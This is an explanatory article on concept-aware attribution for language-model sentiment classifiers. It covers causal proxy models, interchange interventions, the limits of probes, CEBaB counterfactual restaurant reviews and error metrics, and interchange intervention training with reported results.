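# Locating concepts inside language models and using them to explain which words mattered

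## What concept-aware attribution is and why it might help

Concept-aware attribution explains a language model's output by giving each input word several scores, one for each property of the text that people care about, such as the food, service, noise and ambiance in a restaurant review. Each score counts only the influence that passes through the part of the model assigned to that property. Ordinary attribution gives each word a single score for its effect on the output. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* and tried it on sentiment classifiers that predict one of five ratings for a review.

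In the worked example, a restaurant reviewer found the music too loud and the decorations tasteless, but the waiters friendly and the pasta delicious. The classifier predicted a neutral rating, which is sensible, but a model could arrive at that prediction in several quite different ways.

### What a single list of scores leaves out

Suppose an explanation method returns −2 for "loud", −1 for "tasteless", +1 for "friendly" and +2 for "delicious" (the numbers are invented). The scores sum to zero, so the reader learns that the good and bad words balanced. Readers will also guess that "loud" is a complaint about noise, but only because they know English. The scores show only the size of each word's effect, not how the word produced it.

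Two classifiers could both return this list but reach their ratings differently. The first assigns each of the four topics a value (negative, unknown or positive) and then weighs the four values against each other. The second keeps a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant words, whatever they describe. Adding "attentive" next to "friendly" would raise the second classifier's rating but not the first's, because the first had already marked the service as positive. The list doesn't show which classifier produced it, but someone who wants to know which opinions cancelled out needs that information, because in the second classifier only words cancelled out.

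*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about a network's internal units, which can get the same attribution score while doing different jobs. Its example is a small network that adds the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Each contributes 7 to the total of 14, so a standard attribution method gives each a score of 7. Geiger and colleagues note that this is not a flaw in the attribution method, since one number per unit can convey only limited information.

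With one list per concept, the reader could see "loud" lowering the rating through noise and "friendly" raising it through service. Wu and colleagues show roughly this for one of their trained models. The same lists can expose mistakes. In that model, "delicious" also raised the rating through service, even though it doesn't describe service. An ordinary list would hide this mistake, because "delicious" should have a positive score. However, Wu and colleagues print no ordinary list for this review, and even their maps for the unmodified classifier follow one concept at a time. The case for several lists over one therefore rests on reasoning about the design rather than on a side-by-side comparison.

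### Tokens, hidden states and gradients

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, "tasteless" becomes "taste" and "less", and "waiters" becomes "waiter" and "s". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the transformers that Wu and colleagues used. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block processes the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector already there. The vectors at any stage between input and output are called the model's hidden states.

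The layers add context. In another review from the same collection, the reviewer complains of tasteless food. The pieces "taste" and "less" have the same entries in the lookup table in both reviews, so only the mixing inside the layers can separate a complaint about the food from one about the decorations. A concept-aware method therefore looks for concepts in the hidden states rather than in the words themselves. The part of the hidden states assigned to a concept is called its site. A site may be a few units (single numbers), a slice of a vector, or a subspace (a set of directions in the space of all possible vectors).

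To score words, the method needs a measure of influence, and it uses the gradient. The gradient of the output with respect to some number in the model is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. If the rate is 0.5, raising the number by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05. For a hidden state $h$, a small change $\Delta$ and an output $F$,

$$F(h+\Delta)-F(h)\approx \nabla F(h)\cdot\Delta .$$

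The approximation is good for small changes but can fail for large ones, so Zhang and colleagues treat gradient scores as a quick local substitute for changing the model's state. Feature attribution methods score each input feature, here each token, by its contribution to an output, and many of them use gradients. The resulting set of scores is an attribution map. A map is concept-aware when it keeps only the gradients that connect a word to the output through the concept's site.

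### Reading a concept and showing that the model uses it

All of this assumes that the model represents the concept at a particular site. In this literature, a concept is a named property of a text that can take different values. For example, Wu and colleagues used reviews that crowdworkers had labelled negative, unknown or positive on each of the four topics.

The easiest way to look for such a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from the model's hidden states. The model stays fixed during this training. If the probe predicts well, the hidden states contain information about the concept, but the model's output may not depend on that information.

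A network from the appendix of Geiger and colleagues illustrates the gap between what a unit holds and what the output uses. It adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ using three hidden units. Unit A holds $x+y$, unit B holds $x+y+z$, and unit C holds $z$. The output copies B. A probe trained on A recovers $x+y$ every time, even though A plays no part in the answer. If we change only the final step, so that the output is A plus C, A and C matter and B does not. Every answer and probe result stays the same, so we can't tell from them which units matter.

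To tell the two networks apart, someone has to intervene, that is, overwrite a hidden state and watch the output. In an interchange intervention the new value comes from a second run of the same model. The text or data the model is processing is the base input, and the one that supplies the replacement is the source input. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. On the source, unit A holds 9. Run the base again with A set to 9:

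| How the network forms its output | Probe for $x+y$ on unit A | Output on the base input | Output with A set to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies B | perfect | 6 | 6 |
| Adds A and C | perfect | 6 | 12 |

The 12 is 4 + 5 from the source plus 3 from the base, as expected if A carries the running sum. Taking the value from a source input is also practical. Nobody knows which numbers to write into a slice of a vector to mean "good service", but it is easy to find a review that praises the service and copy the slice from there.

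Terminology varies across the literature. Zhang and colleagues classify interchange interventions as "patching". *CAuSE* (2025) uses "base" and "source" the other way round, so the base supplies the value and the source receives it.

The adding network was designed to show this gap, but the gap also appears in models that were not. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the trained models with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Probes did about as well on models trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the models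 started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for the simplest model fell from 84 to 60 percent.

There are two reasons not to rely on those exact figures. The rule for picking out past-tense sentences agreed with the standard labels only 89 percent of the time, so some variation in tense probably slipped through, and the models were small and used designs that predate transformers. The experiment is still convincing evidence that a model can encode a property it has no use for, which is all the conclusion requires.

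*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another way a probe can mislead, besides detecting information the model doesn't use. A powerful enough probe may learn to infer the property from surface cues, so that its success reflects its own training more than the model's. For example, a probe for service could do quite well by detecting traces of the word "waiter". Researchers guard against this by also giving the probe a control task and measuring how much better it does on the real one. This control helps, but only an intervention can show that the model's output depends on the property.

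This is why concept-aware attribution tests a site by changing it before using it to score words. If the site came from a probe alone, the word scores could trace influence through a part of the model that merely correlates with service. When changing the site changes the output as changing the concept in the text would, the concept is causally localised there, and word scores computed through that site can reasonably be interpreted as being about the concept.

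### The argument that such explanations are intuitive

In their conclusion Wu and colleagues call the causally localised representations in their model "very intuitive". They do not define the term. This is a common habit in the field: Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers proclaim models interpretable without explaining what they mean, and a decade later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still finds the concept ill-defined. The claim is easier to assess when it has premises that could turn out false. A reasonable reconstruction has three:

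- The parts carry names that people already use.
- A reader can change a part and predict the result.
- A reader can split the explanation by part.

Familiar names are appealing because they offer something close to what Lipton calls decomposability, the idea that each part of a model "admits an intuitive explanation". Describing a stretch of numbers in the middle of a transformer as "what the review implies about the service" gives it an intuitive explanation that the numbers alone lack. But a name is easy to attach, and the premise requires the site to vary with the service itself, not with whatever tends to accompany it. If good food and good service usually go together in the training reviews, a site labelled "service" may hold something like general satisfaction instead.

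Earlier work shows that this difficulty arises in practice. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) lets an analyst define a concept with examples, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal responses to the two sets, and the direction it finds represents "striped". *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that directions found this way can be entangled with one another and inconsistent from layer to layer. Lipton also warns that a weight can mislead even when its feature has a clear name. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

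The premise about prediction requires the concept to be causally localised in the model as well as clearly labelled. Suppose a reader looks at the mixed review, imagines that the service had been bad, and expects a lower rating. That expectation is a guide to the model only if overwriting the service site with its value from a review that complains about the service also lowers the rating, by about as much as rewriting the review would. This requirement is weaker than simulatability, Lipton's strictest standard, under which a person could work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. Nobody could do that for a twelve-layer transformer. Here the reader predicts only the effect of one change, which seems a reasonable compromise for most purposes, although a correct prediction reveals little about the rest of the model's computation.

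Splitting the explanation by part is the most demanding of the three. An additive model allows it by construction, because its output is a sum of separate terms that a person can inspect one at a time. A transformer doesn't guarantee this separation. The premise requires isolation, meaning that a change to the service site leaves the effects of food, noise and ambiance unchanged. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists collateral damage to other properties as a known risk of intervening on hidden states. It also points out that if changes to two different properties have the same effect on the output, the effect alone doesn't show which property was responsible. Even if the four sites are isolated, words may influence the rating by routes that bypass them, and the four maps would then leave out part of the explanation.

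Even if a model met all three requirements, that would not show that its explanations are intuitive, because that depends on readers. "Very intuitive" is Wu and colleagues' own judgement, which they illustrate with attribution maps of the one mixed review from several versions of their model. They did not ask anyone to use the maps, though such a study is feasible. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people about mathematical formulas, asking what a formula would output and how the output would change as one variable moved across a range, and counted the correct answers. A similar study could show people the four maps and ask what would happen to the rating if the service turned bad.

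### The procedure, step by step

1. Define the concept. Choose a property that people can name and label consistently, fix the values it can take, and collect texts that differ in that property and as little else as possible.
2. Localise it. Either train the model so that one chosen site carries the concept, or search a finished model for a site that already does.
3. Test the site. Run interchange interventions and compare the outputs with those for texts in which the concept really does differ. Then see whether the effects of the other concepts have stayed the same.
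4. Attribute. Score each word by its influence on the output through that site alone, and repeat for each concept.
5. Check the maps. Remove or replace the words with high scores to see whether the output responds as the map implies, and find out whether people who have the map predict the model's behaviour better than people who do not.

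## Choosing a concept and collecting counterfactual examples

Service is a usable concept in restaurant reviews because readers can usually agree on how a review rates it, and it can change while the food, noise and ambiance stay the same. "Authenticity" would probably be a poor choice because readers would disagree about which reviews praise it.

The values a researcher allows a concept to take determine which changes an explanation can cover. In the restaurant reviews, "unknown" means that the reviewer gives no opinion on the topic, so a researcher can ask what would happen if the reviewer had not mentioned the service, as well as if the service had been bad. Many concepts have no such value. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested a method that erases a concept from a model's hidden states, but only on medical posts, where a symptom such as a headache can be absent.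 They did not try to erase concepts such as gender, because a text about a person of no gender has no clear meaning.

### Why nobody sees the true counterfactual

The ideal text for studying service is the review that the same diner would have written if the service had been different and everything else had been the same. Wu and colleagues use a simple causal model to describe how such a review would arise. A diner's experience, $U$, sets the values of the four concepts. These concepts shape the review, along with $V$, the circumstances of the writing, such as style and length. The classifier receives only the finished review. To produce the true counterfactual, one would have to keep $U$ and $V$ fixed, change the service, and have the diner write the review again.

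Nobody can do this, because the diner had one meal and wrote one review. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we see what happened in each case, but never what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can run the classifier on any text and record every number inside it, but they don't have the counterfactual review to run it on. In practice they approximate that review by editing the original or finding another one that resembles it.

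### The CEBaB reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built the collection that Wu and colleagues used. They took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to edit them. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative, and tried to leave everything else alone. The result was 15,089 texts, counting the originals. The researchers illustrate the design with a made-up review:

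| Goal of the edit | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |

Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counts as settled when at least three of the five agree. By that standard, 99 percent of the edits achieved their goal. Agreement on the stars was lower, with a majority for 88 percent of texts, which is unsurprising with five options and no goal to check against.

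These figures show that the workers changed what they were asked to change, but they are weaker evidence that everything else stayed the same. Some edits were light, but many replaced most of the review, and heavier rewriting is more likely to change the tone or emphasis too.

Coverage is also uneven across concepts. Most of the texts with noise labels don't mention noise, and only 208 pairs differ by a change in noise between negative and unknown, compared with 1,316 for food. Conclusions about that change therefore rest on much less data for noise than for food.

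Abraham and colleagues kept each review and its edits together when they split the data, so that no model would be tested on an edit of a review it had seen in training. If any text in a group lacked a majority label, the whole group went into the training set. This makes the test set cleaner than the data as a whole, but test scores therefore provide little evidence of how well a model handles reviews on which readers disagree.

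### Edited pairs and sampled pairs

Wu and colleagues drew 19,684 counterfactual pairs from the human edits for training. Every pair counts in both directions, because a change from good service to bad can be reversed.

They also built 74,574 pairs without edits by matching each original review with others that had the same labels on three concepts and a different label on the fourth. One review can have many such matches, so 1,755 reviews were enough. Where the labels already exist, as they do on many review sites, this takes much less work than editing reviews.

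An edited pair keeps the diner, the restaurant and much of the wording the same, while a sampled pair has only labels in common. The lobster review might be paired with one that praises a cosy atmosphere, great pizza and good service. Both reviews are positive about the food and the ambiance, but different people wrote them about different meals. One may be more enthusiastic than the other, or mention the price, which has no label in CEBaB. Some of the difference in the classifier's output will then be unrelated to service.

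Edits are imperfect too, because a worker changes only the sentences about the service, whereas a diner who had really been ignored for an hour might have written an angrier review throughout. Edits still seem to be the better approximation. Wu and colleagues' explanation models did better when trained on edits than on sampled pairs, even though there were almost four times as many sampled pairs.

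Alongside the sampled pairs, Wu and colleagues included null-effect pairs, in which the counterfactual is identical to the original. For example, if the base and source inputs both praise the service, copying the service site from the source to the base should not change the output, even if the source also complains about cold soup. Without such pairs, a model could learn that every replacement should change the output. The pairs also discourage the model from storing information about the food in the service site.

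### Measuring an effect and the error in predicting it

With a pair in hand, the effect of the concept is easy to calculate. Let $N(x)$ be the classifier's output for review $x$, a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. If $x'$ is the counterfactual version, the individual causal concept effect is estimated by

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}(x,x') = N(x')-N(x).$$

An explanation method has to predict this change from the original review and a description of the intervention, without seeing $x'$. Call its prediction $E(x,c')$, where $c'$ is the concept's new value. The ICaCE-Error is the average distance between prediction and measurement over $n$ pairs:

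$$\text{ICaCE-Error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x')}\text{Dist}\big(\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}(x,x'),\,E(x,c')\big).$$

Suppose that a classifier gives a review the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) for one to five stars, and that an edit making the service negative changes them to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0). The true change is $t=(0.4, 0.1, -0.3, -0.1, -0.1)$. An explanation predicts $p=(0.3, 0.1, -0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$, which has the right shape but is a little too timid. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

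- L2 distance is the length of the difference, $\|t-p\|=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.14$.
- Norm difference compares the lengths of the two changes, $\big|\|t\|-\|p\|\big|\approx|0.53-0.40|=0.13$.
- Cosine distance compares their directions, $1-\frac{t\cdot p}{\|t\|\,\|p\|}\approx 1-\frac{0.21}{0.53\times0.40}\approx 0.01$.

Some worse predictions for the same review show what each distance misses:

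| Prediction | L2 | Norm difference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Half the true change | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| The true change with all signs reversed | 1.06 | 0 | 2 |
| No change at all | 0.53 | 0.53 | undefined |

Cosine distance ignores size, so a prediction of half the true change gets a perfect score. Norm difference ignores direction, so a prediction that bad service raises the rating gets a perfect score if the size is right. L2 distance reflects both size and direction but doesn't show which is wrong. It also gives a low error for missing a small effect. If the true change has length 0.1, predicting no change gives an error of only 0.1. All three metrics are therefore worth reporting.

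None of them directly checks whether an explanation ranks the concepts in the right order of importance. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a separate requirement, called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks service above noise, changing the service should have a larger effect than changing the noise. Toker and colleagues turned this requirement into a score by checking, for two changes to the same text, whether the explanation correctly predicts which one raises each output probability more.

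Averaging the effects over many pairs shows how much a concept changes the classifier's ratings, which can differ from how much it changes human ratings. Changing service from negative to positive adds an average of 0.98 stars to the human ratings in CEBaB, but 1.42 stars to the ratings of a classifier that Abraham and colleagues built from the language model BERT. The effects for food were much closer, at 1.84 stars for humans and 1.90 for the classifier. A faithful explanation of this classifier should give 1.42 as the effect of service, even though that overstates how much service matters to the people rating the reviews.

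Abraham and colleagues used the ICaCE-Error to compare six published explanation methods with a simple baseline. The baseline picks another review that has the labels the counterfactual should have, and predicts the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods matched or beat the baseline on any of the three distances. None of the six had trained on the edited reviews, so the result suggested that counterfactual pairs might help build explanations as well as test them.

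### Language models as writers of counterfactuals

Paying people to edit thousands of reviews is expensive, and language models can now do this instead. Wu and colleagues tried GPT-3 in 2022 and suggested that it could supplement human editors. A year later, Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a CEBaB review, then used the difference in the classifier's output as the explanation. They compared this with matching, which searches a pool of existing reviews for the closest one that has the required value of the concept.

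ChatGPT's edits did much better. Averaged over the three distances, five classifiers and 24 kinds of change, their error was 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included a few worked examples. The best matching method, which Gat and colleagues designed, had an error of 0.52, and choosing a review at random gave 0.66. A small model trained on CEBaB's human edits did slightly better than ChatGPT, at 0.28. Averaging over ten edits or ten matches helped every method.

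Matching still has some appeal because it can be up to 1,000 times faster, but its quality depends heavily on the pool. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the error of their matching method fell to 0.09, so the method can find a good counterfactual if the pool contains one.

However, these scores treat the human edit as the right answer. ChatGPT might score well because it edits reviews much as people do, even if a diner would have written something different. Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets, changing the writer's apparent age, gender or job, and the generated edits again scored best. But GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for that test, which makes the same problem worse.

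Toker and colleagues avoid human edits by creating the whole world from which the texts come. They first write equations for how the concepts affect one another. In one of their three datasets, which consists of interviews with nurses, age has the values 0, 1 and 2, and so does length of service. The equation for length of service is

$$\text{length of service}=\text{round}(0.8\times\text{age}+\varepsilon),$$

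limited to the range 0 to 2, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Take a nurse in the oldest group with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, meaning 20 to 25 years in the job. Now change her age to the youngest group and keep the same noise. The equation gives 0.1, which rounds to 0, or four to nine years. GPT-4o writes an interview from each set of values, using the same outline and personal details and a setting that removes randomness from its choice of words. Because every other input is known and fixed, the second interview is an exact counterfactual within this artificial world. Toker and colleagues call it a structural counterfactual.

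On these datasets, the earlier result reversed. Edits by a language model, this time Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 to 0.51 for the five matching methods. The edits also did worse on order-faithfulness, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.74 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues conclude that imitating human editing had improved scores on CEBaB.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The texts are about 300 words long and involve at least eight concepts, which makes them harder to edit. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the pool for matching, so their shared style alone may favour matching. The best matching method also compares texts using a model trained on the same task as three of the five models being explained. When GPT-4o was the model being explained, which had no such training, the gap narrowed to 0.48 against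 0.58.

The choice of prompt made less difference. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that names the concepts likely to change along with the target, and describe it as the best of four. But in their results, telling the model to keep every other concept fixed gave a slightly lower error, 0.54 against 0.57. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and current ones may edit more carefully.

The structural counterfactuals also don't always convey their intended concept values. Human readers could find or infer 94 percent of these values, but only 85 percent in the dataset of job applications. If an application doesn't convey the candidate's education, changing that value in the equations tests very little. For CEBaB-style work, a sensible compromise is to let a language model write most of the edits and have people check a sample for unintended changes.

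### When a pair changes more than one concept

The most damaging mistake is an edit that alters a second concept. Suppose an editor wants to make the service positive in the lobster review and improves the description of the waiter, but also drops the praise for the decor. In CEBaB's ratings, the first change raises the score by about 0.98 stars on average and the second lowers it by about 0.50. If the effects add, the edited review gains 0.48 stars, roughly half the real effect of service.

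The error then spreads to the model. Suppose a researcher trains a service site so that replacing it reproduces the classifier's output on the edited review. The target output reflects the missing decor, but the model gets information about the edit only through the replacement site. With enough such pairs, the model learns to store some information about ambiance in the service site, and words about the decor will later receive scores on the service map. Testing on similar pairs won't reveal the problem, because the contaminated site predicts them well and a clean one would appear wrong.

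Gat and colleagues measured a version of this effect in their matching method, which learns from edits written by ChatGPT. They trained a small classifier for each concept and used them to discard edits in which another concept had changed. On ordinary reviews, the L2 error was about the same with this filter (0.65) as without it (0.66). They then added faulty edits to the pool. The error rose to 0.70 for the method trained on filtered edits and to 0.77 for the method trained on unfiltered edits, which had learned to prefer faulty edits to sound matches. The filter requires only small classifiers, and an ordinary test may not reveal the harm it prevents.

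Concepts that occur together also bias comparisons between unedited reviews. Suppose 80 percent of reviews with good service praise the food, while only 20 percent of those with bad service do, and the rest complain about it. Comparing the two groups' average ratings would attribute about 2.1 stars to service, which is its own effect of 0.98 stars plus 60 percent of the 1.84-star effect of food. Matching on labels removes the part due to food, but it can't remove the influence of anything unlabeled, such as price if expensive restaurants tend to have better service.

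When one concept causes another, the researcher has to decide whether a counterfactual should change both. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient whose cough has also made their throat sore. One counterfactual makes the cough milder but leaves the throat as it was, which isolates the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis. Another lets the throat improve too, which gives the total effect. When asked for the second kind, GPT-4 eased the sore throat in one of its two printed attempts and mostly left it unchanged in the other. Both kinds are legitimate, but the first is better for concept-aware attribution because the cough site should represent only the cough, with the sore throat represented at its own site.

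## Training a model to keep a concept in a chosen place

A classifier trained only to predict star ratings can spread its information about service over many token positions and mix it with information about the food, because its training doesn't penalize this if the ratings are correct. Researchers can train the model to carry the service concept at a site they choose, rather than search for one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this, called interchange intervention training (IIT).

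### Training on swapped states

Interchange intervention training (IIT) starts from a causal model, here a small program that computes the answer from some intermediate values. The researcher assigns each intermediate value to a site in the network, then runs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its output after the swap closer to the program's.

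Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and", so it should answer "true" only when both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
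| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

Suppose $h_1$ is meant to hold the first input and $h_2$ the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the swap replaces the base value of $h_1$ with its source value. Both inputs are now true, so the program answers "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and answers "false". Without the swap, the network gets (1, 1) right only because each unit also includes a small contribution from the other input, which the swap removes.

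The network gets six of the 32 possible swaps wrong, so its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree, is 81.25 percent. One training update on a swap like this one raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold slightly, after which the network gets all 32 right. Ordinary training could not have targeted this mistake directly, because no real input produces the hidden state (0.45, 0.50).

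The two weights of 0.05 don't change in the update, so each unit still holds a trace of the other input. The model can therefore get a perfect score on swaps even with this trace present, as long as the trace is too small to flip an answer.

In larger networks, the training algorithm works backwards from the output and, at the swapped site, continues into the source run as well as the base run. The network therefore learns both to write the value into the site and to use it from there. If the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) reached zero for every pair of inputs, the network would provably respond to swaps as the program does. In practice, the loss doesn't reach zero, and training covers only a sample of pairs.

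Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on BERT with an artificial language task, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The program first determines how the two verb phrases relate ("happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread") and uses that to relate the whole sentences. Earlier training had brought BERT to about 90 percent accuracy. With IIT at layer 6 or later, both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy came close to 100 percent. A model trained on extra sentences, made by swapping the phrases in the text, also gave perfect answers. But its interchange intervention accuracy stayed very low, so it had not learned to keep the relation between the phrases at the chosen site.

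Another of their experiments used grids of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test grids contained combinations that never occurred in training. A model trained the ordinary way got none of them right, and neither did one also trained to predict each digit from its own quarter of a hidden layer. A model trained with IIT got 94 percent right, but accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers didn't also swap states between different positions in the grid.

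### One training step for a review classifier

These tasks came with a program that gives the right answer after any swap. Nobody has such a program for restaurant reviews, so Wu and colleagues use the classifier they want to explain instead. They train a copy of it, starting from the same weights, and keep the original fixed. The trained copy is called a hidden-state causal proxy model (CPM-HI).

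One step of the training goes as follows, using the review that praises the lobster and decor but complains of a rude waiter:

1. Take the review and its edited version, in which the waiter is friendly. Also pick a source text, which can be any training review that praises the service.
2. Run the original classifier on the edited version and record its probabilities for the five ratings. These are the target.
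3. Run the copy on the source text and save its service slice.
4. Run the copy on the unedited lobster review. At the chosen layer, overwrite the service slice with the saved one, then let the remaining layers finish.
5. Measure the difference between the copy's output and the target, and adjust the copy's weights to reduce it.

Step 5 gives the interchange loss. Training also uses two other losses. Let $N$ be the original, $P$ the copy, $x$ the base text, $x'$ its counterfactual version and $s$ the source text. $H_i$ is the slice for concept $i$, and $c_i$ is the concept's label in $x$. Then

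$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{imitation}}&=\text{CE}_S\big(N(x),\,P(x)\big)\\
L_{\text{interchange}}&=\text{CE}_S\big(N(x'),\,P_{H_i\leftarrow H_i(s)}(x)\big)\\
L_{\text{concept}}&=\textstyle\sum_i \text{CE}\big(\text{probe}_i(H_i(x)),\,c_i\big)\\
L&=1\cdot L_{\text{imitation}}+3\cdot L_{\text{interchange}}+1\cdot L_{\text{concept}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The imitation loss keeps the copy's ratings close to the original's on ordinary text. The concept-prediction loss trains a probe to predict each label from its slice. Unlike ordinary probe training, it also changes the model to make the label easier to predict.

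CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. In the earlier example, an edit that made the service negative changed the original's output from (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0). If the swap has no effect on the copy, it still gives the first list, and the cross-entropy is 1.89. If the copy gives the second list, the cross-entropy is 1.17, the lowest possible value for that target. The subscript $S$ means that both outputs are first softened by halving the raw scores behind the probabilities, which gives the less likely ratings more influence on the comparison.

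### Why the concept moves into the slice

In step 4 the copy processes a review with a rude waiter, but the target comes from a review with a friendly one. Only the slice carries information about this change. To reduce the loss, the copy has to record good service in the slice when it processes the source text. Its later layers also have to use the slice for information about service, rather than the hidden states above the word "rude", which are still there. If those layers kept relying on "rude", the rating would stay too low, which would keep the loss high.

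Like the null-effect pairs, an unrelated source text discourages the copy from storing other information in the service slice. If the slice also carried a complaint about cold soup, the prediction would be worse. This effect is strongest when the source agrees with the edited review on service and nothing else, which Wu and colleagues describe as ideal but did not require. Many of their sources will therefore have praised both the food and the service, and with those sources the copy is penalized little for keeping some praise for the food in the service slice.

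Training with the interchange loss pushes the model to store all the causally relevant information about the concept in its slice, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wu and colleagues write that the model "is forced" to do so, which would be true if the loss reached its minimum on every possible text. In BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, attention blocks in the layers after the site can still bring in information about the waiter from other token positions, although the loss discourages this.

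### Choosing the layer and the size

The researcher has to choose the site before training. Wu and colleagues tried every second layer in the three transformers and five slice sizes, from 1 to 192 numbers. Layer 10 worked best for BERT, layer 8 for RoBERTa and layer 12, the last, for GPT-2. In BERT and RoBERTa, the slices come from the vector for a special marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2, they come from the vector for the final token, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and only that vector can include information from the whole review.

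Later layers generally did better, but for BERT and RoBERTa the last layer did slightly worse than the best one. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helps to have some layers left to process the concept after the swap. GPT-2 doesn't fit that explanation, since it did best with the swap at the last layer, so it is safer to test different layers for each model.

Larger slices also did better in all three transformers, with smaller gains at each increase. Four equal slices can have at most 192 numbers each, because each vector has 768. At that size, the slices fill the whole vector. If price or general enthusiasm affects a review's rating, the copy must then either carry that information in one of the concept slices or move it through other token positions. Smaller slices would leave part of the vector unassigned to any concept, but the error would be higher.

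These comparisons used scores on the test set, and Wu and colleagues then used the best settings for their main results on the same test set. This probably inflates the main results slightly, but the differences between methods are too large for it to explain.

### Results in 2022

Wu and colleagues tested CPM-HI on the CEBaB reviews. To explain a change in service, they swapped in the service slice from a training review with the required label, then subtracted the original model's output on the unedited review from the result. The table gives the ICaCE-Error with L2 distance, so lower is better. The fourth classifier is an LSTM, a design older than the transformer.

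| Classifier | Best earlier method | CPM-HI, sampled pairs | CPM-HI, human edits | GPT-3, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The method performed much better than earlier ones, and it still beat them when trained on sampled pairs, which are easier to obtain. However, the earlier methods had not used counterfactual pairs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the training method.

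GPT-3 did about as well without any training. It received six human edits as examples and wrote a new edit of the review, which then went through the original classifier. Its results depended heavily on those examples. With sampled pairs instead of human edits, its error for BERT was 0.71. Wu and colleagues thought GPT-3 might be too slow and expensive for some uses, although writing about 4,000 edits cost them only around $50. The availability of better models has since weakened that objection.

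Localising the concept did not make the predictions more accurate, either. Wu and colleagues also trained a simpler copy that receives the base text followed by an extra token meaning, for example, "service becomes positive". It learns to predict the original classifier's output on the edited text, with no swap and no assigned site. With human edits, it matched or slightly beat CPM-HI on L2 error for all four classifiers. Any advantage of CPM-HI must therefore come from what people can do with the site, such as computing separate word scores for each concept.

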